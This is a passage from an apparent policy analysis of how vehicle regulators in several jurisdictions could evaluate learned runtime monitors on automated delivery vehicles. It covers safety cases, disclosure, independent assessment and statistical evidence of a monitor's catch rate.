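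The row on dangerous stopping places reflects a gap that SAE pointed out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE reads the regulation as requiring no report under this heading if the vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location, or if conflicts with other traffic occur on the way there. A monitor that often stops the vehicle just beyond a blind bend could therefore cause many near misses that need no report under this heading. A collision would still need a report if it met the injury or damage threshold.

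### China

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, so it would cover the delivery vehicle if China classes it as a goods vehicle. China's representative at the UN said the standard builds on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

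The standard is more specific than the UN guidance about what a vehicle must do after a failure. A Level 4 vehicle, which needs no person to take over, must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its current lane, depending on how severe the failure is. It must also switch on its hazard lights. A Level 3 vehicle must be able to change lanes to reach the roadside if the person does not respond, but it may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

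A monitor with a single alarm that always triggers emergency braking would fit this scheme badly, because the right response depends on whether the vehicle can still drive to the roadside. The vehicle has to brake at once if the detector has missed a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, but it may have time to pull over if mud is gradually covering the lens. The delivery vehicle's makers could distinguish these cases with a graded alarm or a separate check on the camera's condition.

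### The EU, Germany and Switzerland

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, including goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area. This would include the delivery vehicle. An amendment adopted in 2026 revised the provision on automated valet parking and several definitions, according to the European Commission, but left the basic approach in place. The interpretation of the regulation published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) includes technical guidance on describing an ODD.

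*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) combines the EU, German and Swiss definitions of an automated driving system. Under the combined definition, the system must recognise technical malfunctions and the limits of its ODD. If it can no longer drive or reaches those limits, it must perform a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The maker can choose how the system recognises the limits.

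The EU rules also allow the vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. This is hard to confirm after a false alarm from a learned monitor, because nothing outside the vehicle caused the alarm. An operator who sees an empty street through the cameras cannot tell whether the monitor was wrong or a pedestrian has walked away.

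If needless stops count as minimal risk manoeuvres, each of the delivery fleet's ten or so needless stops a day would need such a confirmation. The German rules require a remote supervisor to check the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes for returning to traffic, and either accept it or choose another. In Switzerland, if the vehicle cannot move off by itself, a driver must move it on site.

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from fog banks and power failures to situations that the designers considered too unlikely to include. They argue that how the vehicle should return to traffic depends on the reason. A high risk score alone gives the operator little information for that decision, so an explanation of the alarm would be useful even if it prevented no collisions.

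### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. An organisation must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a vehicle that travels without a responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator. Section 2 requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

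Like the UN rules, the Act sets a standard for the vehicle's driving. It does not prescribe a monitor or an amount of safety credit, and the details come from secondary legislation and the safety principles. The Act also obliges the government to monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles. Because this covers the fleet on the road, it would expose a bad learned monitor mainly through the vehicle's behaviour.

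### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none yet sets performance requirements for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) announces that work on such requirements has begun.

Federal review before deployment therefore depends largely on the vehicle's physical design. If the delivery vehicle lacks equipment that a standard requires, its maker must apply for an exemption. NHTSA may attach conditions to the exemption and change them as the technology develops, for example by first allowing only slow driving in a small area. It could use such conditions to ask for evidence about a monitor. If the maker puts the same detector and monitor into an ordinary van that meets every standard, it needs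 no exemption, and NHTSA reviews neither component before deployment.

The main binding duty after deployment is crash reporting. Under an order NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems within a set time. In June 2025, NHTSA dropped types of crash that had seldom led to further action, but companies must still report most of the crashes the order previously covered. The order covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a missed alarm under it if the pedestrian jumps clear.

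On 31 July 2026, NHTSA also opened a docket on new voluntary guidance. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and the agency plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. The proposed topics include the safety case, safety management, the system's capabilities and continuous safety monitoring. The guidance could influence how companies argue for a learned monitor, but the law would not require them to follow it.

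A clause in a House bill, H.R. 7390, would turn safety cases from a topic for voluntary guidance into a legal duty if Congress enacts it. Adopting the UN's version would also raise a legal problem because, as the Alliance points out, federal safety standards must be objective and measurable so that makers can tell whether they comply. The Alliance suggests putting duties about processes and documents in a separate kind of regulation.

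California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles before testing and before deployment. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code comes unusually close to describing a runtime monitor. The vehicle must have a system that alerts the operator when it detects a failure of the autonomous technology, and it must be able to stop completely if the operator does not take over. But the section requires an alert only for failures the vehicle detects and sets no catch rate, so it does not specify how many of the detector's misses a monitor may overlook.

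### Robots, machinery and the "safety component"

Under EU law, the same learned monitor can have a different status in a robot than in a road vehicle. The road vehicle falls under vehicle approval, but if the makers put their detector and monitor into a small delivery robot that drives on pavements, the robot would normally be machinery. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027.

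That regulation defines a safety component as a physical or digital part, including software, that fulfils a safety function and endangers people if it fails. A part meets the definition only if its maker places it on the market separately and the machine can work without it. A monitor that a supplier sells to robot makers could therefore qualify. One that a robot maker produces only for its own robots would not, because it isn't sold separately, but a neighbouring provision covers machinery with similar systems built in.

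Both provisions concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a monitor falls under either, an independent body must take part in assessing it. A monitor that keeps learning in service clearly fits the description, but it is less clear whether one with fixed weights does. One could argue that it fits because its behaviour evolved during training, or that it doesn't because its behaviour has stopped evolving by the time the customer receives it. A maker would be wise to settle this question early with an assessment body.

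The EU's AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly. Under the 2024 text, it is a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, and it need not be sold separately. The delivery robot's monitor would qualify because its alarm applies the brakes. A monitor that only recorded data for engineers to study later probably would not.

An AI system that is a safety component is "high-risk" under the Act only if the product falls under one of the EU product laws that the Act lists and that law requires an independent assessment. In the 2024 text, a pavement robot's monitor could meet both conditions through the Machinery Regulation. The maker would then need, among other things, risk management, suitable training data, records of operation and human oversight.

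The Commission must take most of the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for road vehicles, but those requirements do not apply directly to vehicle approval. The authority that approves the delivery vehicle therefore works from the vehicle regulations.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. The amendment also shifted the AI requirements for machinery towards the Machinery Regulation, to reduce its overlap with the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation applies first, in January 2027, so it makes sense for a robot maker to start there.

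### What a reference to a standard does in law

Safety standards differ in their legal effect. China made GB 44721:2026 mandatory, so it works as law. In the EU, a European standard can give a "presumption of conformity" once the Commission has listed it in the Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard can then presume that the product meets the legal requirements it covers. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard, has no such effect.

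Kröger and Brettin describe ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as mandatory for showing, in European vehicle approval, that a vehicle reflects the state of the art. An authority can therefore ask for a hazard analysis that includes the monitor.

The UN guidance's references to standards are weaker because the guidance cannot create obligations, so a maker could use a different standard and explain why. Proposals for the guidance cite two Chinese standards, GB/T 34590 and GB/T 43267, which cover the same subjects as the two ISO standards. For safety performance indicators, they cite documents from SAE and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. These proposals do not cite UL 4600.

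The delivery vehicle's makers could still base their safety case on UL 4600, which might make it easier for an authority to review. But conforming to the standard would not oblige the authority to accept the claim that the monitor catches nine in ten of the detector's failures.

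## What a regulator would need to see before relying on a learned monitor

The vehicle rules described so far contain no requirements specific to learned monitors, so a regulator deciding whether to rely on the delivery vehicle's monitor must work out what to ask. The six questions in the table are a proposal and do not come from any law or standard. Each should be answered with a document, so that an inspector can compare the answer with the software on the vehicle and, later, with what happened on the road.

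| Question | Document that answers it | Does current law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which hazards does the monitor cover? | The full list of hazards and triggering conditions, each marked "monitor", "other safeguard" or "not covered" | Partly. European authorities can ask for the hazard analysis, but not specifically for these marks |
| 2. How much safety credit does the maker claim? | One page giving the rate of undetected failures with the monitor and without it | No. The UN rules will require a safety case, but no separate figure for a monitor |
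| 3. What does the monitor share with the detector? | An inventory of shared sensors, computers, data and staff, with a joint test for each shared cause of failure | Partly. In European approval, the independence condition of ISO 26262 matters if the maker splits a requirement between the two |
| 4. On how many real detector errors did the maker test it? | A test report that counts people, not images, and names both software versions | No. The UN rules will require tests, but no number of detector errors |
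| 5. What happens after an alarm? | Tests of the whole path from alarm to standstill, and a record of needless stops | Partly. EU rules require a safe stop after a malfunction, but set no figure for needless stops |
| 6. Which changes trigger a new review? | A change plan agreed with the authority | Partly. UN rules on software updates cover a retrained monitor, but do not single out a monitor whose detector has changed |

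In the United States, federal law requires none of these documents before an ordinary vehicle goes on sale.

The rows marked "not covered" are the most useful part of the first document. The makers might assign the woman in a dark coat to the monitor, the snapped camera cable to a hand-written check, and the child behind the van to a lower speed. The man lying in the road would not be on the list, because nobody on the team thought of him. A regulator might think of him, since it receives reports from many companies. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove through construction zones at speed, and its vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. After incidents like these, a regulator could tell every maker to add a row for the situation involved.

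The second document needs the failure rates both with and without the monitor. At the invented tolerances, the delivery vehicle fails to respond to one crossing pedestrian in 1,000 without the monitor and one in 10,000 with it. The first figure is the risk the regulator accepts if the monitor turns out to be worthless. If that risk would be tolerable, the regulator needs far less evidence that the monitor works.

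A percentage alone does not answer the fourth question. Suppose the makers report that the monitor caught 57 of the 60 people the detector had missed, a catch rate of 95%. This does not establish with 95% confidence that the true catch rate is at least 90%, because a monitor with a true rate of 88% would catch 57 or more about 6% of the time. If the monitor failed to catch three people, the test would need to include at least 76 people the detector had missed. The regulator also has to know whether the 60 cases came from the street, from degraded images or from a simulator.

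A regulator cannot answer the fifth question with ordinary brake tests. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles that no human will drive. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that these vehicles would still have to meet the same stopping distances, but that the standard does not address whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". In the delivery vehicle, appropriate braking depends on the detector and the monitor.

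The sixth question will probably cause the most friction, because developers retrain their models often. Sensible triggers for reassessment would be a new detector, a new monitor or alarm threshold, a different camera, a wider ODD, or the breach of a safety performance indicator. The authority need not repeat its whole review each time. After retraining the detector, the developer could test the monitor on the new detector's failures and submit the result. The authority would reopen the case if the safety credit had fallen, or if there were too few new failures to tell.

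### Who sees the safety case

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House as H.R. 7390, would prohibit the sale of an automated driving system unless its maker has developed a safety case. NHTSA would also have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. The required contents include hazard analyses, redundancies, the limits of the ODD and the maker's acceptance criteria. These would partly answer the first and third questions, but the list does not include a monitor's catch rate or the number of errors that rate is based on.

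The bill's definition of a vulnerable road user explicitly includes people in wheelchairs and is broad enough to cover someone lying in the road. But the vehicle only has to detect vulnerable road users "likely to be present", and manufacturers could argue that this excludes someone lying in the road.

Under the bill, manufacturers would hand over the safety case only "upon request". Regulators would not approve it before sale, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks, director of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, had criticized this arrangement in an earlier draft. His testimony compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" (Brooks, 2026). The bill as introduced kept the arrangement.

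Developers have two main arguments for limited disclosure. The first is that it protects trade secrets, a concern several participants raised in an earlier discussion of NHTSA's data-sharing policy, according to Government Technology. A safety case for the delivery vehicle would list the conditions in which the detector and the monitor fail together. Competitors could learn a lot from that list, as could anyone who wanted to make the vehicles crash. The second argument is flexibility. Bob Latta, the bill's sponsor, called its structure the "most nimble and narrowly targeted" way to legislate, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). If submission were routine, a company that releases a new version every two weeks would submit 26 safety cases a year.

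Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish the whole safety case, but a weak reason to keep it from the regulator, who can hold it in confidence. Brooks complains that manufacturers already redact crash data broadly without any reasonable claim of confidentiality, so it would be better for the regulator to decide what to withhold. The number of versions is a more serious problem, but manufacturers could deal with it by routinely submitting the six short documents and keeping the full safety case ready for inspection.

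Disclosure on request works especially badly for a monitor, because a regulator needs a reason to ask, and that reason is usually a crash. According to Covington, NHTSA opened an investigation of the driverless-car developer Avride in May 2026 after reviewing crash reports and video. But missed alarms without a crash do not reach NHTSA, so the agency might not read the safety case until the monitor had failed to prevent an injury.

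The dispute will probably continue into 2027. A House panel advanced H.R. 7390 by 12 to 11 in February 2026, after its Democratic co-sponsor withdrew her support. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Farrah (2026), speaking for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, asked senators to include a federal framework for autonomous vehicles in the next long-term transport bill. Work on that bill now looks likely to continue in 2027 (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*).

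### Who assesses it

The company's own engineers know the monitor best, but they also want to release the vehicle. A hired assessor has less stake in the release, but the company pays the assessor and can choose a different one next time. An authority has neither conflict of interest, but it usually has less expertise and depends on the company for data.

UL 4600 allows the first two options, because its independent assessor may be an employee. The UN rules combine all three. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation called for periodic independent audits of the safety management system, both internal and external, and let authorities demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests to support a safety claim.

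The United States came close to trying the second option. NHTSA (2024) proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which applicants would have submitted independent assessments of their safety cases and their conformance to industry standards. The Federal Register version (NHTSA, 2025) also had sections on the assessor's summary report and on "reliability and credibility disclosures". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (Auto Innovators, 2025) asked who would qualify as an independent third party and how the process would fit with self-certification.

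NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. According to Covington, the agency's notice cited industry comments suggesting that few companies would take part, and safety advocates' concern that a voluntary programme would not be comprehensive enough. Both criticisms were about the programme being voluntary, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether compulsory independent assessment would work.

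An assessor can test a learned monitor as well as read the argument for it. Before the makers train the monitor, the assessor could take a random tenth of the fleet's recordings and withhold them from the makers. Later, the assessor would run the finished detector on these recordings, find the people it missed, and count how many of those misses the monitor catches. The makers could not have tuned the monitor to these failures. However, a tenth of the recordings contains only about a tenth of the failures, so the fleet would have to record about 290,000 crossings to give the assessor 29 failures. A smaller sample could still expose a badly exaggerated catch rate. If the makers claim that the monitor catches nine in ten failures and it catches only four of the assessor's ten, something is wrong with the claim.

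### Numerical thresholds or arguments

Claims Journal reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants objective tests of driving competence so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. NHTSA aims to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends. Auto Innovators expects an objective federal standard. Their frequent opponent Brooks also expects one, for different reasons. He calls reliance on voluntary standards "a fool's errand" and wants mandatory minimum performance. The UN rules set no numerical limits and instead let the manufacturer argue that the remaining risk is reasonable.

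Thresholds are easier to enforce than safety arguments, and they treat every company alike. A regulator that relies on arguments may favor a company that writes well, even if its product is worse. But a threshold can measure the wrong thing, such as the monitor's catch rate. In the fog example, removing the detector's errors outside fog made the vehicle slightly safer but reduced the catch rate from 75% to 50%. A law requiring a catch rate of at least 70% would have banned this safer vehicle while allowing the original.

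A limit on undetected failures for the vehicle as a whole would avoid this, but track tests cannot verify it. Testers would need about 30,000 crossings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails to respond to fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. If they staged 50 crossings by a dummy in a dark coat, a vehicle that fails on one such crossing in 50 would still pass 36% of the time. Track tests are better at exposing gross failures, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

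Regulators could, however, set objective rules for the evidence without first deciding how safe is safe enough. They could require a stated confidence level, a minimum number of independent detector errors, and tests on the same software versions that the company intends to sell. They would still have to judge whether the hazard list is complete and whether a shared camera matters.

### End-to-end driving models

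The six questions assume that the monitor has a detector to check, which an end-to-end driving model may not provide. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Japan's October 2026 paper, such models can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they rely less on detailed maps. One of the paper's concerns, which bears directly on monitoring, is that little of the model's decision-making is visible.

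The step-by-step process that Japan proposes could be slow. Under its terms of reference, the next UN drafting group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which must be technology-neutral. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with a rule for end-to-end models alone. It would fit better with a rule that every driving system needs a check on its decisions, with evidence of what the check shares with the system.

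For the maker of an end-to-end delivery vehicle, three answers would change. A "detector error" would become a path that passes too close to a person, so the maker would have to label the people in its recordings and compare their positions with the model's paths. The inventory of shared parts would matter more, because a monitor that reads the driving model's internal activations depends on the network it checks. Retraining would also affect more of the evidence, because it may change any part of an end-to-end model's behaviour, whereas new planning software in a conventional vehicle does not change the errors its detector makes on the same images.

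Developers can train a driving model to draw boxes around people as well as output a path, and a monitor can inspect those boxes. But the path does not have to depend on the boxes, so the model could mark a pedestrian correctly and still drive towards her.

Another approach is to run a separate system alongside the model. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end model with a conventional driving stack that acts as a safety check. A human driver still supervises that car, so safety depends less on the check than it would in the delivery vehicle. The conventional stack also has to find pedestrians, probably with a trained detector, so the regulator would have to ask what the two systems share. The check must also be able to overrule the model. The monitor in the simulated encounter with animals could not do this.

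### Whether regulators can judge such a file

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no authority has judged a safety case under it, and authorities are still working out how they will. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop on applying the new rules first met on 15 October 2026, with Canada, France and Japan as co-chairs and a mandate until November 2028. A European Commission paper from the same month lists testing a safety case's suitability among the items that need more work.

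NHTSA has more experience with crashes and exemptions than with safety cases. Its investigation of Avride shows that it can find a pattern in video and incident reports, but judging whether 60 detector errors are a fair sample takes a different skill. Its reviews can also be slow. The robotaxi company Zoox applied in September 2025 for an exemption that would let it charge for rides, and Covington reports that NHTSA had not decided by late June 2026.

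A regulator could easily have too few staff to review every safety case. Suppose ten companies each submit a safety case for a new version every month, and a team of four needs three months to review one properly. Reviewing all 120 cases a year would take 30 teams, or 120 reviewers. A regulator with 12 reviewers could review one case in ten.

Adding reviewers does not guarantee that anyone will examine a safety case properly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the Nimrod's safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident and found that it had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ,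 the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly, and the responsible team at the Ministry of Defence accepted it.

All three kinds of assessor were therefore involved, and all three failed. Haddon-Cave attributed this partly to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Work on the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The assessors' reviews were no more independent than two models that both fail in low sun. People could easily come to believe the same of a delivery fleet that has gone a year without a collision, even if nobody has searched its recordings for missed alarms.

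Finding the worst faults in the Nimrod's safety case took no technical expertise, since anybody who counted the open hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished. But the Nimrod was an old aircraft with conventional technology, so its history doesn't show whether officials can understand a neural network. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and easier to understand and to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong.

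A regulator with few specialists can check the monitor by tracing one claim back to the raw data. An inspector could choose ten of the 60 detector errors in the makers' test report at random and ask to see the recordings, the detector's output and the time of each alarm. If 12 of the 60 were actually artificially degraded images, the sample would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of them.
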